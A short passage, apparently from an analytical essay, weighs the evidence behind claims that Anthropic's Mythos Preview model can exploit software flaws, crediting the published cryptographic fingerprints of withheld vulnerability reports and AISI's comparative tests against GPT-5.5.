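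Listing each side's interests helped least in reaching a verdict, because both sides had plenty to gain. Anthropic's promises were more useful. With its announcement, it published cryptographic fingerprints of documents describing flaws it couldn't yet reveal, and said it would release the documents after developers had time to fix the flaws. Readers can't tell from a fingerprint whether a document contains anything worthwhile, but they can judge that once it is released. OpenAI gave outsiders no comparable way to check its fears about GPT-2 in 2019, though it released a small version of that model.

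AISI's tests were the most informative. AISI compared Mythos Preview with its rivals on the same tasks, reported where it failed, and made clear that nobody was defending the simulated networks. All the other major evidence of a leap in exploiting flaws relied on Anthropic to run the model. Even so, AISI's first results made GPT-5.5 look just as good, and readers learned only from the second set that AISI had tested an older version.
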